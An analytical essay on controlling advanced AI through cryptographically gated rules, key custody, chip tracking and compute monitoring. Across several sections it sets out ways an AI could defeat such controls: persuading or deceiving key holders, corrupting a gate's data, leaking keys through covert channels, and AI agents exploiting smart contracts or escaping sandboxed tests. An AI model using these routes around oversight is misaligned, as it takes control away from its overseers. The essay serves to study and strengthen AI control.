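The Chip Security Act, the chip control closest to becoming US law, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them. The act aims to stop smuggling to China, but it would not make smuggled chips stop working.

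The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration was discussing the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. By early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

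One likely method of tracking chips depends on attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. But if somebody copied the chip's private key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China.

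Nvidia has opposed stronger controls. In a 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", its security chief, David Reber, argued that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, only vulnerabilities that need fixing, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. This argument is strong against hidden controls but weaker against a licence check with a published design, which buyers would know about and could have audited. Even so, an open control can contain bugs, and attackers would have a very strong incentive to steal its keys. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off.

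An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. Each GPU signs its readings with a credential that Nvidia installs during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), and US officials can use the results to audit where the chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, and it cannot disable them. Before the new requirement, Jacobs considered the software a weak defence against smuggling because operators could decline to install it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

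China objects to such controls for the opposite reason. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Chinese officials also questioned whether location tracking could give the United States access to secure systems. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has a backdoor, but the general suspicion is understandable, because a US regulator that signed the licences could shut down a Chinese data centre by not renewing them. China would be more likely to accept such chips if it helped to audit them and if no single government controlled the signing keys.

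## The people and institutions that hold the keys

The grid controller loads any rule file that carries the regulator's signature. If the regulator signs a file that raises the limit from 50,000 households to 5,000,000, the controller will let the AI black out a whole region, even though every part of the system is working as designed. Every design with updatable rules has an authorised way to change them, so it can prevent violations only by those who don't hold the keys and can't get a holder to use them. An AI that can send messages to the regulator's staff might get them to sign a file.

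Engineers could close this route by making the rules permanent, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the rules or replace a signature scheme after a mathematician breaks it.

### The life of a key

A private key starts as a random number, and an attacker who can predict the random number generator can calculate the key. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the chip in the USB key generates and stores this number, which protects it from copying. But the chip will sign any hash it receives, so a thief who has taken the USB key or an official who has been deceived can still use it to sign.

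Keeping the key in a single chip also makes it easy to lose. If the chip fails, nobody can sign new rules, and the controller keeps running the old ones until somebody visits it and installs a new public key. The regulator can register a spare chip with its own key, but this gives thieves a second target.

Many organisations replace their keys on a schedule, called rotation, so that an undetected copy eventually stops working. If the regulator changes its key every January, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, so rotation offers little protection against an AI that needs the key only once. Rotation also has the same weakness as a change of signature scheme, because a thief who can sign with the old key can install a new one of their own.

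Revocation cancels a key before its scheduled replacement. The cancellation has to reach every controller, including those that engineers keep offline for safety. To handle this, a controller can accept new rules only with a recent confirmation, signed with a separate key, that the regulator's key is still valid. An attacker who cuts the connection can then block updates but can't use a cancelled key. Revocation still only helps once somebody notices that a key has leaked.

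### Requiring several signatures

A regulator can depend less on any one person by giving keys to *N* people and requiring signatures from *M* of them. Suppose there are five holders, three must sign, and an AI tries to trick them into approving a bad rule file. Each has a 10% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The AI succeeds if it fools three, four or five of them:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

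There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five, and 5 ways to choose four. The chance is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Requiring more signatures lowers the chance further but makes lost keys a bigger problem. The last column of the table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being missing or broken when the holders need it.

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance that the AI fools enough holders | Chance that too few keys are left to sign |
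|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three signatures out of five looks like a good compromise, but the figures for deception depend heavily on the holders' errors being independent. Suppose all five holders read the proposed rules on the same display, and their 10% chance of error comes entirely from the chance that someone has falsified it. Then either all five see the real rules or all five see false ones, and the AI has a 10% chance of deceiving them whether the regulator requires one signature or five.

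The figures also cover only one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.86% chance of success, the AI would probably succeed within 81 attempts. But if it approaches all five holders each time, every failed attempt leaves at least three who weren't fooled, and any of them can raise the alarm. The protection therefore depends partly on detection, specifically on holders reporting strange requests instead of ignoring them.

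### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, had an arrangement of this kind. On or about 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The hacked Bybit wallet required at least three people to approve a transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer but approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the correct address in the interface (Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*). The attackers didn't have to steal a signing key or forge a signature.

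If three signers each had an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of fooling all three would be 0.1%. In practice the extra signers added little protection, because they all trusted the same falsified interface. The request they approved changed who controlled the wallet, rather than just moving money. The equivalent for the grid would be a signed update that replaces the regulator's public key with the attacker's, letting the attacker set any limit.

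Rivas and colleagues suggest a signing device with its own screen, which can show the holder what they are about to sign even if an attacker controls their laptop. This works only if the holder can understand what the screen shows, so the researchers would have preferred a simpler wallet whose requests people can read. They also think an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft.

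In Wang and colleagues' design, the signing chip receives only a hash of the rule file, and the hash of a bad file looks as random as the hash of a good one. The grid regulator's five key holders must therefore trust the signing terminal to hash the file they have read. The terminal is offline and checks its own software, so it is much harder to tamper with than an ordinary web interface, but five terminals running the same software share the same flaws. A separate device could display "limit: 50,000 → 5,000,000" in plain text, and the controller could reject any limit above 200,000, whoever signs it. Long and complicated rules are harder to protect this way. If an AI drafts 300 pages of rules and also writes the summary that the holders read, all five holders depend on one source, even if each has a separate screen.

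### Persuading a key holder

An AI might also show the key holders the real rules and convince them to sign. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, a way around the security protocol. They hypothesize that persuasion is uncertain and that an AI relying on it risks detection. They would make persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by splitting a secret among them.

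The best recent evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

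In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These results make it hard to argue that an AI will be no better at persuasion than a skilled human, but they don't show how often a trained key holder would give in. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, who had no duty to resist and could lose only part of £1. Giving a policy a higher rating has no consequences for the rater, whereas signing a file that blacks out a region could end a key holder's career. A key holder could also consult colleagues or refuse to discuss the matter. But the models were not superintelligent and usually had only a quarter of an hour, so the experiments don't set an upper or a lower limit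 on the risk.

These results are more useful as a guide to how the key holders should work. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An operator who has to let an AI communicate with key holders could impose the same limits, though a superintelligent system might not need volume to be persuasive. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims, so someone other than the key holders should check the facts.

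The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a September 2026 follow-up, typically ten months after the conversation. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading wouldn't protect a gate that accepts a signature immediately, because the holder's regret would come too late. Requiring holders to confirm their signatures after a delay might help, but the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect would be gone after a week.

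The chances of persuading several people also probably don't multiply as neatly as they do in the table. The AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which suggests that similar approaches work on many kinds of people. One convincing argument for an emergency change could win over all five holders, especially if they discuss it with each other.

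### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Since the early 1960s, the United States has used locks called permissive action links on nuclear weapons to prevent anyone from arming them without the correct codes. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, arming a weapon takes two different codes, entered at nearly the same time so that nobody can do it alone. The codes usually change on a regular schedule. In the terms used above, this is two-of-two authorisation with rotation.

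US government documents don't treat the locks on nuclear weapons as sufficient on their own. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes them as "supplements to the administrative controls" on the weapons. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that they "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and combines them with operating procedures, security and safety rules.

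The US Department of Defense has used coded locks on nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, and it still plans for detection and response. Its *Nuclear Surety* describes the other safeguards. Before people can work with nuclear weapons, officials investigate their background, assess their health, check their personnel file and interview them, and evaluations continue for as long as they have the job. At least two certified people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise when something is being done incorrectly. Guards, patrols and sensors protect the site, and mock attacks test the defences. The security standard's first principle is to deny unauthorised access, and its second is to regain control immediately if that fails.

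US Department of Defense rules also separate duties. People with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might defeat the controls, cannot serve on two-person teams that could gain access to a weapon. A gate's operator could copy this rule by never giving a signing key to someone who knows the gate's unpatched flaws.

No US nuclear weapon is known to have detonated without authorisation, but this was also true before the locks existed, so the record doesn't show how much the locks reduce the risk. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a warhead can't persuade its guards and is in storage most of the time, while the grid controller has to process commands all day.

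The locks on US nuclear weapons show why holders might weaken their own controls. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never at any other time. The missile code was reportedly set to 00000000 for 15 years, which made an ordered launch easier but weakened the protection against an unauthorized one. Similarly, an engineer who has to restore power during a storm might keep three signing keys in one drawer.

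### Who may sign

These measures protect the authorised holders' control but don't show that those holders should have it. Wang and colleagues leave professional and governmental bodies to write the rules. They suggest that a parliament could use multiple signatures to approve rules by majority vote.

The number of signatures required to make a change also determines who can block it. If five governments each hold a key and all five must sign, each can veto any change, including the repair of a dangerous mistake. If three signatures are enough, any three governments can impose rules on the other two.

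Stopping an AI could require fewer signatures than giving it more freedom. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* proposes that the US government hold a kill switch over China's leading AI laboratories and that China hold one over America's. Either government could then act on a danger that the other denied, but it could also shut down its rival's laboratories during a trade dispute. The paper compares this arrangement to mutually assured destruction and acknowledges the "deficiencies and close calls" of that doctrine.

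A government can also control keys it doesn't officially hold. If all five holders live in one country, a government that can force one of them to sign can probably force three. This links their failures as closely as a shared falsified display would, but better displays won't help, because the holders know exactly what they are signing. Putting the holders in different countries makes coercion harder, as long as their governments don't cooperate.

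*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek more control over advanced AI as it becomes more aware of the implications for national security. It also cites a RAND finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A company may therefore have to give its own government access to its systems to protect them from foreign governments.

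Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, and could use it to seize power. A secure gate would not prevent this if the same people held its keys, and it could make their power harder to resist. A government normally depends on clerks, engineers and soldiers to carry out an unjust order, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a newspaper. The grid controller would enforce a signed rule that cuts off opposition districts as reliably as one that protects hospitals, and a dissenting engineer couldn't override it.

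The controller could accept only rule files that have been public for thirty days, which would give courts and voters time to object. This partial remedy would also delay urgent repairs by thirty days, and it would do little to restrain a government that already controls the courts.

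## Harm done through permitted actions

The grid AI can do serious harm even if nobody steals a key, forges a signature or finds a bug in the controller, and the regulator signs exactly the file it meant to sign. This is because the controller blocks only commands that leave more than 50,000 households without power. Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this harm, since it only makes the controller enforce the same rule more reliably.

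### Four ways to do harm without breaking a rule

A rule can fail to cover a harmful case. The 50,000 limit counts households but not hours, so it allows the AI to leave 49,000 households without heating for all of January. The AI could do this without being hostile. If its job is to cut costs, a long outage in a remote district may be the cheapest plan that the rule allows. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent that optimizes within its clauses exploits exactly the cases where those clauses differ from the intended protection.

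Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. The AI takes a spare transformer out of service for maintenance, then shifts load onto a neighbouring line, then shuts down a reserve power station. No household loses power, so the controller forwards each command. After a few dozen such commands the grid has no reserves left, and the next ordinary storm blacks out the region without any further command for the controller to block.

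Nobody could test all such combinations in advance. With only 20 permitted commands there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten, and McCann notes that the possibilities multiply with every tool an agent receives. A rule about the state of the grid works better. If the controller refuses any command that would reduce reserves below 10%, no sequence of commands can use them up. But somebody has to think of reserves first, so harm by combination often results from a missing case.

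The gate may also rely on false data. The controller uses a table to look up how many households each breaker supplies. Suppose the AI also maintains the customer records behind that table and lists several occupied tower blocks as empty. The controller then counts 45,000 households for a command that cuts off 60,000. A hostile system can therefore make the gate's model less accurate through routine clerical work.

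Finally, an AI can do harm through advice. Suppose it writes a monthly report for the utility's managers and recommends, with sound figures, installing remote switches in place of hand-operated ones and not replacing engineers who retire. The managers agree each time, and ten years later nobody can run the grid without the AI. A gate can limit a report's length, but it can't test whether following the advice is wise. McCann's guarantee doesn't cover the content of what models write, which he leaves to training and filters that he considers fallible. This is a large omission, because today's models already out-argue elite debaters.

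### Whether humans can write adequate rules

The design by Wang and colleagues depends on assumption H3, that humans can write adequate rules for foreseeable risks. They treat H3 as a premise and don't defend it at length, writing that whether the rules are comprehensive is "not a technical issue". This is a fair way to divide the work, but in their subtitle they promise provable safety under extreme threat models, and much of that safety depends on H3.

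H3 is plausible for their self-driving car. Besides the steering limit, they suggest rules that make the car brake for obstacles and keep its distance when changing lanes. These rules use a few quantities that the controller can measure. The harm they prevent follows within seconds, and engineers have a century of crashes to learn from. But a car could still obey every rule while driving a heart-attack patient away from the hospital.

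Outside such machinery, the word "foreseeable" in H3 is a problem. Under H3, society is considered safe if humans cover the risks they can foresee, even though the system may do things nobody foresaw. Human traffic specialists still have to write the rules, and the infinitely intelligent AI in Wang and colleagues' threat model would presumably find every gap in them.

The formal version of H3 is also limited because it checks each command separately. The module's decision logic consists of pure functions, which keep no memory between commands. It can directly enforce a cap on how many households are without power right now, but it can enforce a cap on total outage hours only if another component keeps a running total and supplies it as part of the current state. Engineers can add a counter for each total they think of, but a counter can't measure how a report will affect what its readers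 do next year.

### A rule against losing control

Loss of human control is the threat to society that people most often fear from a superintelligent system. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for it even in emergency planning, and a gate would need much more exact thresholds than emergency planning does.

One possible rule is that no command may disable the off-switch. The controller can enforce this, but the operators might not dare to use the switch, because hospitals would lose power if the AI stopped. A regulator could try to prevent such dependence by forbidding the AI to run more than half of the grid. But the dependence in the earlier example arose because managers chose not to replace their engineers, and that choice was not an AI command that the controller could block. A ban on influencing human decisions would cover this case, but it would also forbid every useful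 answer, since useful answers influence decisions.

Control depends on what would happen if people wanted something else. Humans control the grid if the AI would stop when they told it to, but if nobody told it to stop for a year, the record of that year doesn't show whether it would have. Schneider's monitors can't enforce secrecy for a similar reason.

A regulator can still enforce a substitute rule. For example, the controller could reject the AI's commands each month until engineers have run the grid by hand for a day and signed a confirmation. This rule is precise, and it would preserve one part of human control by keeping the engineers in practice. But it wouldn't show whether the managers still make their own decisions or merely approve the AI's recommendations.

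### What a daily yes or no can carry

Limiting an AI to fewer possible outputs gives it less room for influence and restricts covert channels, the hidden ways of sending information that Lampson described. The capacity of an output, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the AI could choose from. An AI that may answer one yes-or-no question a day can send at most one bit a day, which is still enough to leak a 256-bit key in 256 days.

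The AI can reach this ceiling only if it ignores whether its answers are right. The bits of a key look random, so the AI would have to give a false answer on about half of the days to send them. An operator who later checks the answers would soon notice. Suppose the AI can give at most three wrong answers a year without being noticed, and its accomplice knows the right ones. It can then send information only by choosing which days to be wrong. There are about 8.1 million ways to choose up to three days out of 365, which gives about 23 bits a year.

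An AI limited to one yes-or-no answer a day can also send information by choosing when to answer. If the operator releases each answer the second the AI gives it, the AI can choose among 86,400 seconds as well as between yes and no, so it can send 17.4 bits a day instead of one. Holding every answer until noon closes this channel.

| What the AI may send each day | Most it can smuggle out in a year | Time to send a 256-bit key |
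|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at noon, with at most three errors a year | 23 bits | 11 years |
| Yes or no at noon, with no check on accuracy | 365 bits | 256 days |
| Yes or no at any second it chooses | 6,350 bits | 15 days |
| A page of 3,000 characters | About 1.1 million bits | Less than a day |

The last row is based on Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English text carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are predictable from those before them.

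Narrowing the output reduces its usefulness along with the risk. A daily yes or no gives the operator at most 365 bits a year, far too little for a repair plan or a new drug. The 23-bit figure applies only to questions whose answers somebody can check. People would most want to ask a superintelligent system questions they can't answer themselves, and it could lie more often on those.

Channel capacity measures how much information an AI can smuggle out, not how much harm it can do. When an AI is asked whether a new AI is safe to release, a single false "yes" could do more damage than a year of unrestricted reports.

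### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are the nearest thing to a large natural experiment in enforcement by code. They are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many independent computers, and they hold and pay out money according to their code, with no official approving each payment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), they routinely secure more than $100 billion. Their rules are exact and their code is usually public. The money they protect is itself a record on the ledger, which makes this the easiest case for a gate.

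The best-known failure is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and raised roughly $150 million in 2016. Its terms gave the code priority over any written description of it. On 17 June that year, somebody used a flaw in its withdrawal code to take 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The attacker forged no signature, and the network processed every transaction as valid. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was legitimately theirs because the code allowed the withdrawal.

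Most of Ethereum's users did not accept this. The contract's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, while developers wrote a change to the ledger that would return it to the investors. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. A minority refused because they believed nobody should overrule the code, and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic.

When the code permitted something that people found intolerable, they noticed and overrode the code. They could do this because the contract happened to include a delay and because the loss was a ledger entry that they could agree to rewrite. Such rescues are rare, and the harm from a blackout or an epidemic can't be undone this way.

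A decade of experience has not ended such losses. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from users of the trading application Balancer. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They tried to exclude thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people, leaving cases where the contract's own code allowed the transfer. In simulation, ten AI models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million.

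The models may have memorized some of these attacks from their training data, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these (56%) for up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. A year earlier, models had exploited 2%, for about $5,000.

They also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running one of them on all the contracts cost $3,476. Finding only two flaws is fairly reassuring, though the models may well have missed others.

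OpenAI's EVMbench benchmark contains 117 flaws from 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them in February 2026, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity are not exploitable in practice.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran a stricter test using 22 real thefts that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a profitable attack in 110 attempts. The contrast with SCONE-bench may be partly due to the conditions. SCONE-bench gave each agent a million units of currency and the details of its target, while Peng and colleagues made their agents gather this information and prepare the tokens themselves. All these results are probably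 out of date, because Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the ability of Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview to develop attacks a "step-change".

The benchmarks give different estimates of how capable the AI agents were, but the contracts in SCONE-bench and in Peng and colleagues' collection had already lost money to real attackers. This is considerable evidence against the idea that exact rules and reliable enforcement are enough. It is weaker evidence against proof-gated designs, because most contracts come without a formal proof. Requiring a proof that nobody can withdraw more than they own would have stopped the DAO theft and probably many others. But that requirement is easy to identify after a theft, and it concerns money, which is much easier to define than control or health.

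### Narrower jobs, newer rules, more refusals

Using gates only where adequate rules are feasible, as with steering limits, is good advice for cars and breakers. But smart contracts show that even a narrow domain can have inadequate rules. Separate gates can also miss harmful combinations. A power controller may allow an outage for 40,000 households while a water controller allows a low reservoir. With the pumps stopped and the reservoir low, a town is left without water. The approach fails completely for research, planning and advice, which are among the main reasons to want a superintelligent system.

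Wang and colleagues rely on updates, so H3 has to hold only for current and near-future risks. Updates work well when the first failure is small, somebody notices it, and the regulator can respond before the next one. They can't help if the first failure is catastrophic. The time to respond can be short, as it was for one flawed smart contract. Xiao and colleagues could not find a way to contact its developer, and a real attacker drained about $1,000 through the flaw four days after the AI had discovered it. Near-future risks are also hard to judge when the share of contracts that AI models can exploit rises from 2% to 56% in a year.

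A regulator could also refuse everything outside a short list of approved actions. Cutting the permitted commands from 20 to five reduces the number of possible ten-command sequences from about 10 trillion to about 10 million, few enough for a computer to check one by one in a simple simulation. But if a storm cuts power to a hospital and the switching sequence that would restore it isn't on the list, the system can't use it. Operators who run into this problem often enough will probably lengthen the list. A short list of commands also doesn't limit the advice the system can give unless the operator restricts its text too.

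AI might help to write better rules. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer agents" that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. For the grid, such an agent could describe 49,000 households without heating in January and ask the regulator whether this is acceptable. The idea is promising because people recognise a bad outcome more easily than they imagine one. However, Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested it, and the drafter would have to find every gap that matters, since an attacker needs only one. The contract benchmarks are a reason for caution. OpenAI found that agents sometimes stop after identifying a single flaw without auditing the rest of the code, and the best configuration that Peng and colleagues tried on EVMbench found 47.5% of the flaws.

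A formalizer that is weaker than the system it helps to govern will miss gaps in the rules that the stronger system can find. If the formalizer is equally capable, people have to trust it not to leave a gap on purpose. They can't replace that trust with a proof that the rules are adequate, because the proof would need a formal statement of what people want, which is what they asked the formalizer to write.

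## The detection that prevention still needs

Nobody can prove that the regulator's rules are adequate, so people will discover some gaps in them only from the damage that results. The other assumptions behind a gate can also be false, often without setting off an alarm.

| Assumption | How anyone would learn that it had failed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous AI runs on machines that carry the locks | Somebody finds unregistered chips or reports them | Perhaps never |
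| Nobody has opened the trusted hardware | An inspector finds a broken seal | At the next inspection |
| Only authorised people use the keys | A signed file turns up that no key holder signed | Possibly after it takes effect |
| Nobody can forge signatures | As for a stolen key, unless someone publishes the attack | Possibly after a forgery takes effect |
| The AI can act only through the gate | Someone notices unexplained traffic, or a victim complains | During or after the escape |
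| The rules forbid everything harmful | People suffer harm that the rules allowed | Afterwards |

Unregistered chips may be the hardest to notice, because nobody has told the inspectors that they exist.

### Unregistered chips

A licence check restrains only the chip that contains it, and the grid controller restrains only the AI connected to it. If somebody trains a similar AI on unregistered chips, neither will stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that an international agreement must control all computing capacity large enough to break it. They divide the work into three tasks:

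- **Preventing escape:** making sure that monitored facilities don't do forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think monitored facilities can be managed, but not with locks alone. Like the draft treaty on superintelligence, they rely on inspectors and cameras, with cutting the power as a last resort. Instruments would also measure power use and network traffic, and officials could rerun a declared training job to check whether it produces the declared result. Offline licences would reduce the time inspectors spend on site.

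New chips also look manageable, because so few companies can produce them. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility and stop production at any factory they couldn't track. If this worked perfectly, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

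That single search would be hard. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

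### How small a data centre must be to disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match its computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Visible from outside | Known data centres of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
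| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they based the 10,000 figure on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

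Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden data centres. A steady load of 10 MW could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and the United States has millions of customers whose consumption could disguise a 0.1 MW facility. Someone hiding a data centre can generate power on site, and a government can close its airspace to foreign drones. Eavesdropping on internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

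Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much computation the agreement allows. Two of the proposals they compare ban training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The strictest proposal, the same draft treaty, bans runs above 10²⁴ and would monitor clusters of chips from about 16 H100s upwards. One H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s about nine and a half months, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a site that large. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take the same time on 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container.

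The limit will probably have to come down, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a dangerous AI halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 in less than seven years. Low-bandwidth training reduces how much data the chips must exchange, so chips in separate buildings can work together over slower connections. A developer could then replace one conspicuous site with a hundred containers, or use consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

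They conclude that the search for hidden capacity will fail before the other two tasks do. Without a way to find hidden chips, monitoring under an agreement is limited to the computing power that its members choose to reveal. Their analysis covers only discovery, so it doesn't establish whether anyone could close a hidden facility before it finished training.

### Opened cabinets, copied keys and harmful rules

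Tampering with trusted hardware is easier to look for, because the inspectors know where the hardware is. They still have to visit it, though, and an attack such as WireTap may leave nothing for them to see. A tamper sensor can also fail unnoticed, because a dead sensor sends no alarm, just like a working one that has detected no tampering. The grid controller could send a signed, numbered "all is well" message every minute, so that a missing message would raise the alarm. But an intruder who had extracted the controller's signing key could keep sending these messages.

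Copying a key may leave no trace, but operators can make its use visible. Suppose the grid controller accepts a rule file only after the file has spent a day in a public log that nobody can delete entries from. Each day the regulator compares the log with its own records and cancels any file it didn't sign. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

Such a log would reveal forged signatures as well as stolen keys, so it offers some protection if an AI secretly breaks the signature scheme. This works only if the attacker can't forge the log's own entries or the signature on the cancellation order. The regulator's staff also have to read the log every day, even after three years without an incident, because the delay gives no protection if nobody is checking.

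The gate's records can't reveal a bad rule, because every command it forwarded complied with the rules. If the AI leaves 49,000 households without heating for all of January, the controller's log shows only permitted commands. The regulator has to measure what the rule was meant to protect, for instance by tracking indoor temperatures or hospital admissions. Pérez-Acle's result, that evidence of a forbidden act becomes conclusive only once the act has happened, doesn't apply here, since nobody has broken a rule.

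Isolation was the assumption that failed most visibly in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI, by its own account, found that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April. These incidents involved ordinary sandboxes, so they test assumptions about isolation, not cryptographic enforcement. But most of the gates described so far also assume isolation.

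### Nine barriers at 99%

Wang and colleagues list nine attack paths against their gate, and an attacker needs only one of them. The following calculation is purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose that each of nine barriers has a 99% chance of holding for a year, and that they fail independently. The chance that all nine hold is

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914,

which leaves an 8.6% chance of at least one breach. Over ten years the chance that all nine hold is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

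| Assumption | Chance of harm in one year | Chance of harm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, and nobody notices in time | 8.6% | 60% |
| Half of each barrier's risk comes from one shared cause | 4.9% | 40% |
| All the risk comes from one shared cause | 1% | 9.6% |
| Independent failures, and people stop 90% of breaches before they do harm | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Correlated failures reduce the risk here, because a single breach is enough to do harm and failures that happen together leave fewer years with a breach. Correlation raises the risk when barriers back each other up, as with key holders who all read the same falsified display. If an attacker had to defeat all nine barriers, the probability of it getting through would be 10⁻¹⁸ a year with independent failures, but 1% with a single shared cause.

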